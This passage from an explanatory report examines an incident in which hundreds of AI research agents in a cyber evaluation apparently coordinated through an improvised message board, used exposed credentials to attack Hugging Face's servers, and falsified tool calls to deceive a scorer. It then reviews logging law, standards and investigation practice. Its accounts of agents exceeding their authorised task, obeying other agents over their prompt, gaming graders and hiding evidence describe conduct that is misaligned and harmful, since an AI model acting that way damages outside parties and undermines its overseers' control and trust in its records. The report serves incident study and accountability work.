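| Found the agent, or the agent behind an automatic message, but not the call | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

Their more detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which would bring the total to 101, so one of the counts must be wrong, but the error makes little difference. They conclude that agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it.

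In a sample of 100, 99 successes are consistent with a true share as low as about 94.6% at the 95% confidence level, and 93 successes are consistent with a true share between about 86% and 97%. A separate method gave an estimate that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity had disappeared when their working environments were reset, which fits the estimate from the sample.

The test also covers only messages on the main board, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication on the software server. The agents also exchanged some files through outside services. Because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for the board's address, an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever visiting the board would probably be missing from the dataset.

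### Working out the time of each action

Board entries had timestamps, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover the time of every action quickly enough. They got round this by looking for places where an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between:

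```
time of entry k = t1 + (k − k1) / (k2 − k1) × (t2 − t1)
```

Here the agent saw the time t1 at entry k1 and the time t2 at entry k2. If it saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:10 at entry 160, the method puts entry 130 at 14:05. This assumes that entries are evenly spaced in time, so a single command that ran for eight minutes would make the estimate inaccurate.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Errors for times that are actually unknown are probably larger, because known times tend to cluster, so the test favours stretches where many times are known. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the true times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

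The timestamps are accurate enough to order events that are hours apart, but sometimes not to show which agent did something first. Three agents appear to have falsified tool calls shortly before the agent whose announcement made the idea popular did. They may have done it first, or the timestamps may be wrong.

The two reports seem to disagree by seven hours about when the message board began. OpenAI puts the first write to the board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say an agent founded it at about 23:00. They also say this agent had been creating test folders for seven hours before it used one to ask for help. OpenAI is therefore probably giving the time of the first folder, and Wijk and colleagues the time of the first message. The server's log would show a new folder in both cases, so only the agent's reasoning shows when it began using folders to communicate.

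### From a request for help to the attack

The transcripts and the board together support the following sequence, with times in UTC:

1. At about 08:00 on 9 July, the agent that founded the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help with its task. It asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.
2. At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that somebody had exposed online, and posted them.
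3. At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data they shouldn't. Another agent repeated this successfully and posted how to do it.
4. An agent called MARB051 saw the post, dropped its other work, raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.
5. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Of 533 that had already been active on the board, over 90% took part. At about 16:00 they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

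OpenAI's table of events lists the main technical steps at 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07, so its report and the one by Wijk and colleagues agree closely on their order. But OpenAI says the agent found 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

The connection between the request in step 1 and the search in step 2 is much weaker than the rest. Wijk and colleagues write that 38148c picked up this assignment, but they added the passage away from OpenAI's offices and couldn't recheck the transcript. They infer that MARB051 probably gave the order because the agent's reasoning after it found the credentials includes the phrase "Need immediately report to MARB". The phrase is a good reason to think so, but it doesn't show that MARB051 was acting on the original request.

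Even if it was, the search might have happened anyway. OpenAI reports that agents in unrelated training runs had found exposed Hugging Face credentials in May and used them. On 8 July, before the request, other agents were asking on the board for evaluation material from Hugging Face. This could be a case of pre-emption, like the second fraudulent email that the reader never opened. Without the request, 38148c or another agent might have searched for credentials a few hours later.

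A removal test on the assignment could have helped, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. They could query only GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%.

In one related experiment after the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, switching to the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses for its products could reduce these attacks more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the bare research set-up contributed a lot, but it doesn't show what effect any one message had.

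### What counts as the instruction?

OpenAI's instruction was the evaluation prompt, which prohibited what the agents did. The agents knew this, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Nobody had told them to follow instructions on the board, whereas in the invoice case the orchestrator told the payer to act on whatever the reader sent.

They often did so anyway. The coordinator named PHASEONE, which had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments passed parts of them on to others. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Agents that received an assignment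 didn't necessarily carry it out, and most of PHASEONE's assignments were about fooling the scorer. PHASEONE sent some orders during the attack on Hugging Face but wasn't one of the attack's main organisers.

Messages on the board could also restrain agents. One agent had gained access to somebody's email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked for consent on the board, another agent refused on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea. It treated a stranger's refusal as binding, although the original prompt, which ruled out the whole attack, had much less effect.

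But direct orders explain only part of the attack. A model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found signs of a direct assignment in 25. The others could have joined after reading posts that said the attack was working and credentials were available, but gave no instructions. AttriGuard's distinction between content that informs and content that steers would be hard to apply here, because news of a successful break-in did both.

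Both the answer and which agents look responsible depend on what an investigator means by an instruction. If an instruction has to come from somebody with the authority to give it, the only one was the prompt, and the agents disobeyed it. If it's any request that an agent treated as an order, many agents received one from another agent, though probably not most of those that joined the attack. If it's any text that changed what an agent did, the posts about the successful break-in may matter more than the assignments.

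The agents' willingness to follow other agents may come from their training rather than from any text in the logs. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had increased sharply during one of the main model's training runs. Tracing messages can't reveal a cause in training, because training took place before the agents read their first prompt.

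People also made decisions that affected the outcome. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were already using the software server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. An investigator who asks only which agent gave the order would miss these decisions.

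### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but very rarely stopped. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion at the end of July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Fortune relied on Hugging Face's account, and Hugging Face didn't have the recorded reasoning. The finding comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts, though the statements in them are explicit.

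The three investigations also reached different conclusions about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to find out how the scorer worked. A model classified this as the primary motive of about 60% of the 100 sampled agents, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the primary motive of about 30%.

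Hugging Face had only the actions as evidence, and an agent that downloads a private dataset could have either motive. The agents' reasoning is better evidence, but it doesn't settle which motive they had. In the same 100 transcripts, 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts, so most had both interests. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully. It's safer to say that understanding the scorer was an important aim than to rely on the 60% figure.

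### False entries and unreliable analysts

About 7% of the transcripts contain tool calls that the agents falsified, so these transcripts don't match what happened. The agents did this to deceive a scorer they imagined, and showed little interest in deceiving people. Wijk and colleagues identified 96 such transcripts, but there are probably more, because the model that searched for them missed several cases the investigators already knew about. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They saw no sign that an agent had changed earlier entries in its transcript.

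OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless those logs differ from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

A signature or hash chain wouldn't have exposed these entries, because they were false when the harness first recorded them. The recorded reasoning was more useful, because the agents wrote openly about falsifying tool calls and apparently didn't try to falsify the reasoning.

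The board's history is less certain because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to delete or edit messages, and they think it unlikely that agents altered much. If someone had stored a hash of the board elsewhere on 12 July, investigators could have checked whether messages posted by then were later changed.

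The investigators also had to trust AI agents to read the logs. Their analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages, and the work used about $400,000 of computing credits. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately, although they never caught it lying.

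Wijk and colleagues had little choice but to use AI, since nobody could have read that much text in six days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a smaller effort, in which the company ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 logged events. According to ZenML, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, because commercial models refused to help analyse the attack code. Safety filters also hindered Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI switched the filters off. An investigator without the provider's help may have to rely on a weaker model.

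OpenAI controlled much of what the public could check. It set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. These left out some questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, including how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove anything non-public from the published report. The private version had over a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

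### Which findings hold

Hugging Face's own records contained the same credentials and storage account as OpenAI's transcripts, so readers don't have to trust the transcripts to believe that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The figure of about 1,200 agents is also solid, because it closely matches the number of transcripts that contain the board's address, which a simple text search can count. The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's reading of each transcript and includes some agents that may have joined only briefly. It could be off by quite a lot without changing the conclusion that hundreds took part.

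The order of the main events is probably right too, because they were hours apart and several kinds of record show the same order. Some agents explicitly stated that they were exceeding their task, which is good evidence that at least those agents knew it. The exact reach of the coordinator and the ranking of motives are much less certain. The claim that all the falsification was small applies only to the falsification that investigators could detect.

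The coverage figures are less reassuring when a dispute concerns a single agent. Suppose Hugging Face wanted to know who had told a particular agent to download a dataset. The agent might have read the instruction during a period missing from its transcript because of a reset. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such periods. The investigators could tell who wrote them, but not what the writers had read just before.

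## What laws and standards ask of agent logs

The outside investigators in the Hugging Face case could read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI had kept them and agreed to share them. The European Union will soon require some companies to keep logs, but its rules don't require a record of which text led an agent to act. The technical standards that could cover this are mostly drafts. US courts readily accept computer logs as evidence, but they are likely to examine a reconstruction of what caused an agent's action much more closely. They can also hold a company liable without such a reconstruction.

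### The EU's logging duty

The logging requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to *high-risk* systems. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the developer chooses the fields. As Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

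Three other articles cover oversight and storage:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (trusting a machine too readily), override it and stop it |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
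| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Give oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum, which is short for a commercial dispute. In England, a supplier usually has six years to sue over an unpaid invoice, and by then the company could lawfully have deleted the log. When several companies' agents share a task, each company keeps only the part of the log "under its control", and neither article requires anyone to combine the parts.

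An agent can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and policing. The number of agents and their freedom to act make no difference. Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers' invoices or running a hacking test, so Article 12 wouldn't cover the furniture maker's agents or OpenAI's evaluation. It would cover the recruiter's system that scores CVs, including the CV with a hidden instruction.

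Some systems with a listed use are not classed as high-risk because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A company might try to claim it for a sub-agent that only extracts text from documents, although an instruction injected into a document would enter through that sub-agent.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Zhao, the amending regulation of July 2026 sets two start dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

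Article 73 of the Act, on serious incidents, deals with causes more directly. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually within 15 days of learning about the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The reporting duty depends only on the link between the system and the incident, so a provider can meet it without finding out which email or message its agent followed.

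### Standards that are mostly drafts

Harmonised standards could make Article 12 more specific. If a company follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, listed their logging standard, prEN 18229-1, as "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage by 28 August. Zhao compared current guidance on agent logs but couldn't read either standard.

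In its public guidance, the security group OWASP asks developers to log a tool call's arguments. A July 2026 draft on AI documentation from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later. Zhao notes that it therefore has no field for the approval step that determines whether an agent's action goes ahead.

The most detailed of these drafts on authorisation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An earlier version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), reuses existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. One is OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. Kasselman and colleagues also wanted audit trails to record which user had delegated the work. In September 2026 they published a working-group version,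 draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

The draft requires tamper-evident audit records and sets a minimum list of fields. API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, lists the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the resource, the decision, a correlation ID and any risk information behind the decision. Zhao counts seven fields, including the action requested. For the invoice payment, such a record might look like this:

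```
agent:            payer
acting for:       bookkeeper
resource:         company bank account
action:           send_payment
decision:         allowed
correlation ID:   7731
risk state:       normal
```

A payment to Marlow Timber's real account would produce the same record, except for the correlation ID. Zhao criticises the minimum fields because they omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient or, here, the account number. The gap is less serious if the bank also stores the correlation ID, because an investigator can then use it to find the account number in the bank's records. Zhao would add the arguments to the minimum fields and tie each approval to the exact arguments it covers. Another draft proposes a signed record that covers the exact bytes of the approved request.

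Under the draft, if the bookkeeper clicks "OK" in the agent's own interface, that click does not by itself authorise anything. The harness has to connect it to a grant from the authorisation server. This makes sense because the agent's software produces both the question on the screen and the record of the answer. In Zhao's worked case, the email to the press address had a confirmation of this kind but no grant. The draft doesn't specify which actions need a person's approval; in that case, the firm's own policy did. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty, and its requirements apply only to software that claims to implement it.

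*Authenticated delegation* would let a service check whom an agent is acting for before it acts. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials: one that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a signed statement of what the user has delegated and with what limits. The result depends on how those limits are worded. A delegation to pay suppliers up to £10,000 would have allowed the payment to the fraudster, while one that allowed only accounts on file would have ruled it out, provided that the software checking the payment had access to the file. Nian and colleagues add that these credentials cover the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run.

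There is broad agreement that agents should be auditable. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability as the third of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from AI companies and government institutes. Traceable identity, legibility and human oversight are separate principles, so the list doesn't treat a good log as a substitute for any of them. Bengio and colleagues describe the main report as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and say that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

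### Computer records in a US court

If the furniture maker were American and the dispute reached a federal court, whoever offered the log would first have to *authenticate* it, that is, produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also allowed a written certificate from a qualified person, who can authenticate a copy by confirming that its hash matches the original's. These requirements are fairly easy to meet, and the other side can still argue that the log is wrong.

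Zhao cites a test that suggests how they might do that. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues (2026) introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain on that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

*Hearsay* is a statement made outside court that somebody offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it, partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. But the Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as a person's assertion, so a record that a machine makes by itself isn't hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), an appeals court accepted a Google Earth image because the program had automatically placed the marker that showed certain coordinates. The marker would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it.

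The logged call to send_payment is similar to the automatic marker. The fraudster's email is a person's statement, but the hearsay rule wouldn't exclude it because an investigator would offer it to show what the reader read, not to prove that Marlow Timber had changed banks. If an employee typed "approved" in the invoice register and the company offers that word as proof of approval, the company would need the *business-records exception* in Rule 803(6). This covers records that a business makes routinely, at about the time of the event, using information from somebody with knowledge, unless the circumstances suggest that the records are untrustworthy.

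Logging an outsider's claim doesn't make it a reliable business record. In *United States v. Vigneau* (1999), an appeals court held that Western Union's routine forms couldn't prove who had sent money, because the senders had supplied their own names and weren't part of the business. Likewise, the furniture maker couldn't use its log of the reader's message to prove that the account ending 4471 belonged to Marlow Timber.

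The hearsay rule may not exclude an AI agent's recorded reasoning, even though Wang and colleagues class it as a mere self-report. If a clerk had written "I used the new account because the supplier asked us to", the note would be hearsay when offered to prove the clerk's reason. The same sentence written by the payment agent might not be, because a model isn't a person. Roth (2017) argues in *Machine Testimony* that some machine output needs its own safeguards, since juries may have to rely on its credibility without being able to cross-examine anyone.

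A reconstruction written after the payment is harder to admit as evidence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about an accident as a business record, because the railway had taken it mainly for use in litigation. An investigator's report on the invoice run would probably need an expert witness. Under Rule 702, the side calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Courts often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

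A court can examine the results of a removal test, which show how often the agent makes the payment with and without the email. A model's answer about which step was responsible is much harder to defend, because such answers are often wrong on the benchmarks.

A lawyer might try to avoid these questions by submitting the model's analysis without an expert. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would stop this. Machine output would have to meet Rule 702 whenever the same evidence from a human witness would. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. It would probably cover a report in which a model names the responsible agent, but not a plain list of tool calls. Even if adopted, it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

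A company can also be penalised for losing a log. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a party didn't take reasonable steps to keep electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the lost information can't be replaced. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party. But the rule doesn't cover information that the company never recorded. A company that leaves content capture off may therefore be legally safer than one that captures everything and later deletes it, which is a bad incentive.

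Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly answers this. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows a link is likely. The directive mainly covers injury and damage to individuals' property, so it wouldn't help a company that had lost £8,400 to a fraudster.

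### Causing an action and being responsible for it

Sometimes a court doesn't need to know what caused a system's output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot and had a screenshot of it. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay. The airline had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, and nobody had to establish which text had produced the advice.

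Someone can also help cause a harm without being responsible for it. The bookkeeper's blameless request helped cause the payment to the fraudster. A manager who decided that nobody needed to telephone suppliers about new bank details might bear much of the responsibility without appearing in the log. To assign responsibility, a court has to decide who owed a duty to whom and whether they met it, as well as what caused the harm, and a removal test can't be used to decide those questions of duty.

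Nian and colleagues nevertheless claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They define a system as accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations, so the claim follows almost directly from the definition. Air Canada had to pay without such an audit. But to recover the money from any supplier of the chatbot, the airline would probably have needed to show what had gone wrong. Detailed records may therefore matter more for dividing the loss among the companies involved than for compensating a victim.

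Nian and colleagues answer four objections. They argue that monitoring dashboards are not enough because they can omit approvals, callers' identities and protection against tampering. They also argue that even if bad actions are blocked, somebody still has to explain the actions that were allowed. They expect the problem to remain with better-behaved models, because failures can come from tools, outside services and human approvals. In response to complaints about overhead, they say their own checker adds a few milliseconds to each call.

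Nian and colleagues have less direct evidence that existing systems fall short. They report 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. They present these findings, which measure weak security rather than missing records, only as a sign that the projects probably wouldn't meet the stricter requirements of an audit.

People's decisions need records too. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale and colleagues (2026) propose a hash-chained log that connects events in a model's development and deployment to the approvals and waivers behind them. Nian and colleagues object that the log leaves out tool calls and delegation between agents. But the log could record decisions that an agent's trace can't, such as who allowed a training run or an evaluation to continue after an alert.

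### Blaming the nearest person

An approval log can also make the wrong person look responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take manual control of a plane that normally flew itself.

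British courts made a similar mistake when they convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, after the Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed money missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, but the sub-postmasters couldn't inspect Horizon to look for such evidence. In 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmasters knowing.

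The furniture maker's bookkeeper could end up in the same position if the payer asked for approval 200 times a day. The log would have the bookkeeper's name beside every payment, including the one to the fraudster. Approving that many payments one by one could encourage the automation bias that Article 14 is supposed to address. Zhao suggests that people approve limited batches through the authorisation server instead.

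This objection is a good reason to record more about each approval rather than to stop recording approvals. If the log also stored what was on the bookkeeper's screen, how long it was there and how many other requests were waiting, it might show that nobody could have spotted the false account number. That would help clear the bookkeeper and suggest that whoever designed the process was responsible.

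### Keeping less

More detailed approval records also put the bookkeeper under closer surveillance, and full logs contain customers' and suppliers' data. A log kept for one purpose can later be used for another. In May 2025, a US judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users with no part in the dispute had asked it to delete.

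Nian and colleagues reply that companies can record selectively, redact and encrypt, but they acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to reconcile detailed records with data-minimisation rules. Zhao would keep only the fields an auditor needs to decide a claim, and limit access and retention. This works well for authorisation, since a payee, an amount and a grant take up little space, but not for tracing causes, because a removal test needs everything the model read. If a company ran its tests early and then deleted the text, Marlow Timber would have to trust the results.

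### Access to the model as well as the log

METR thinks logs aren't enough for the most serious incidents. Its *Updates* page dates its proposal for independent investigations to 28 July 2026, a month before METR and Redwood staff published their findings on the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents and have outside researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

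The researchers would ask what the agents were trying to do, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved in similar situations. They would also search the training data with classifiers. For a more thorough investigation, the developer could run a removal test on the training data instead of a prompt, by removing parts of the data and seeing how the resulting model behaves. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that METR would accept narrower ones first so that the public gets basic facts sooner.

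The Hugging Face investigators had six days and couldn't run the main model, so their work was much closer to the narrow version. Access to the model matters because the same action can have different explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly worked against its developer. According to the post, researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

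Air accident investigation offers a model for separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame. Under international rules, its only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and US law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports in lawsuits for damages. People may speak more openly to an investigator if nobody can use the report against them in such a lawsuit. Victims who sue can use the factual evidence but still have to prove their own case. If AI investigations followed this model, Hugging Face might learn from a report why OpenAI's agents attacked it but be unable to use that report to claim compensation.

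Outside investigators would still depend on the company's recording tools. On 6 October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat recording tools as security-critical. Later that month, it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, in which one tester from METR and one from Redwood found several new vulnerabilities.
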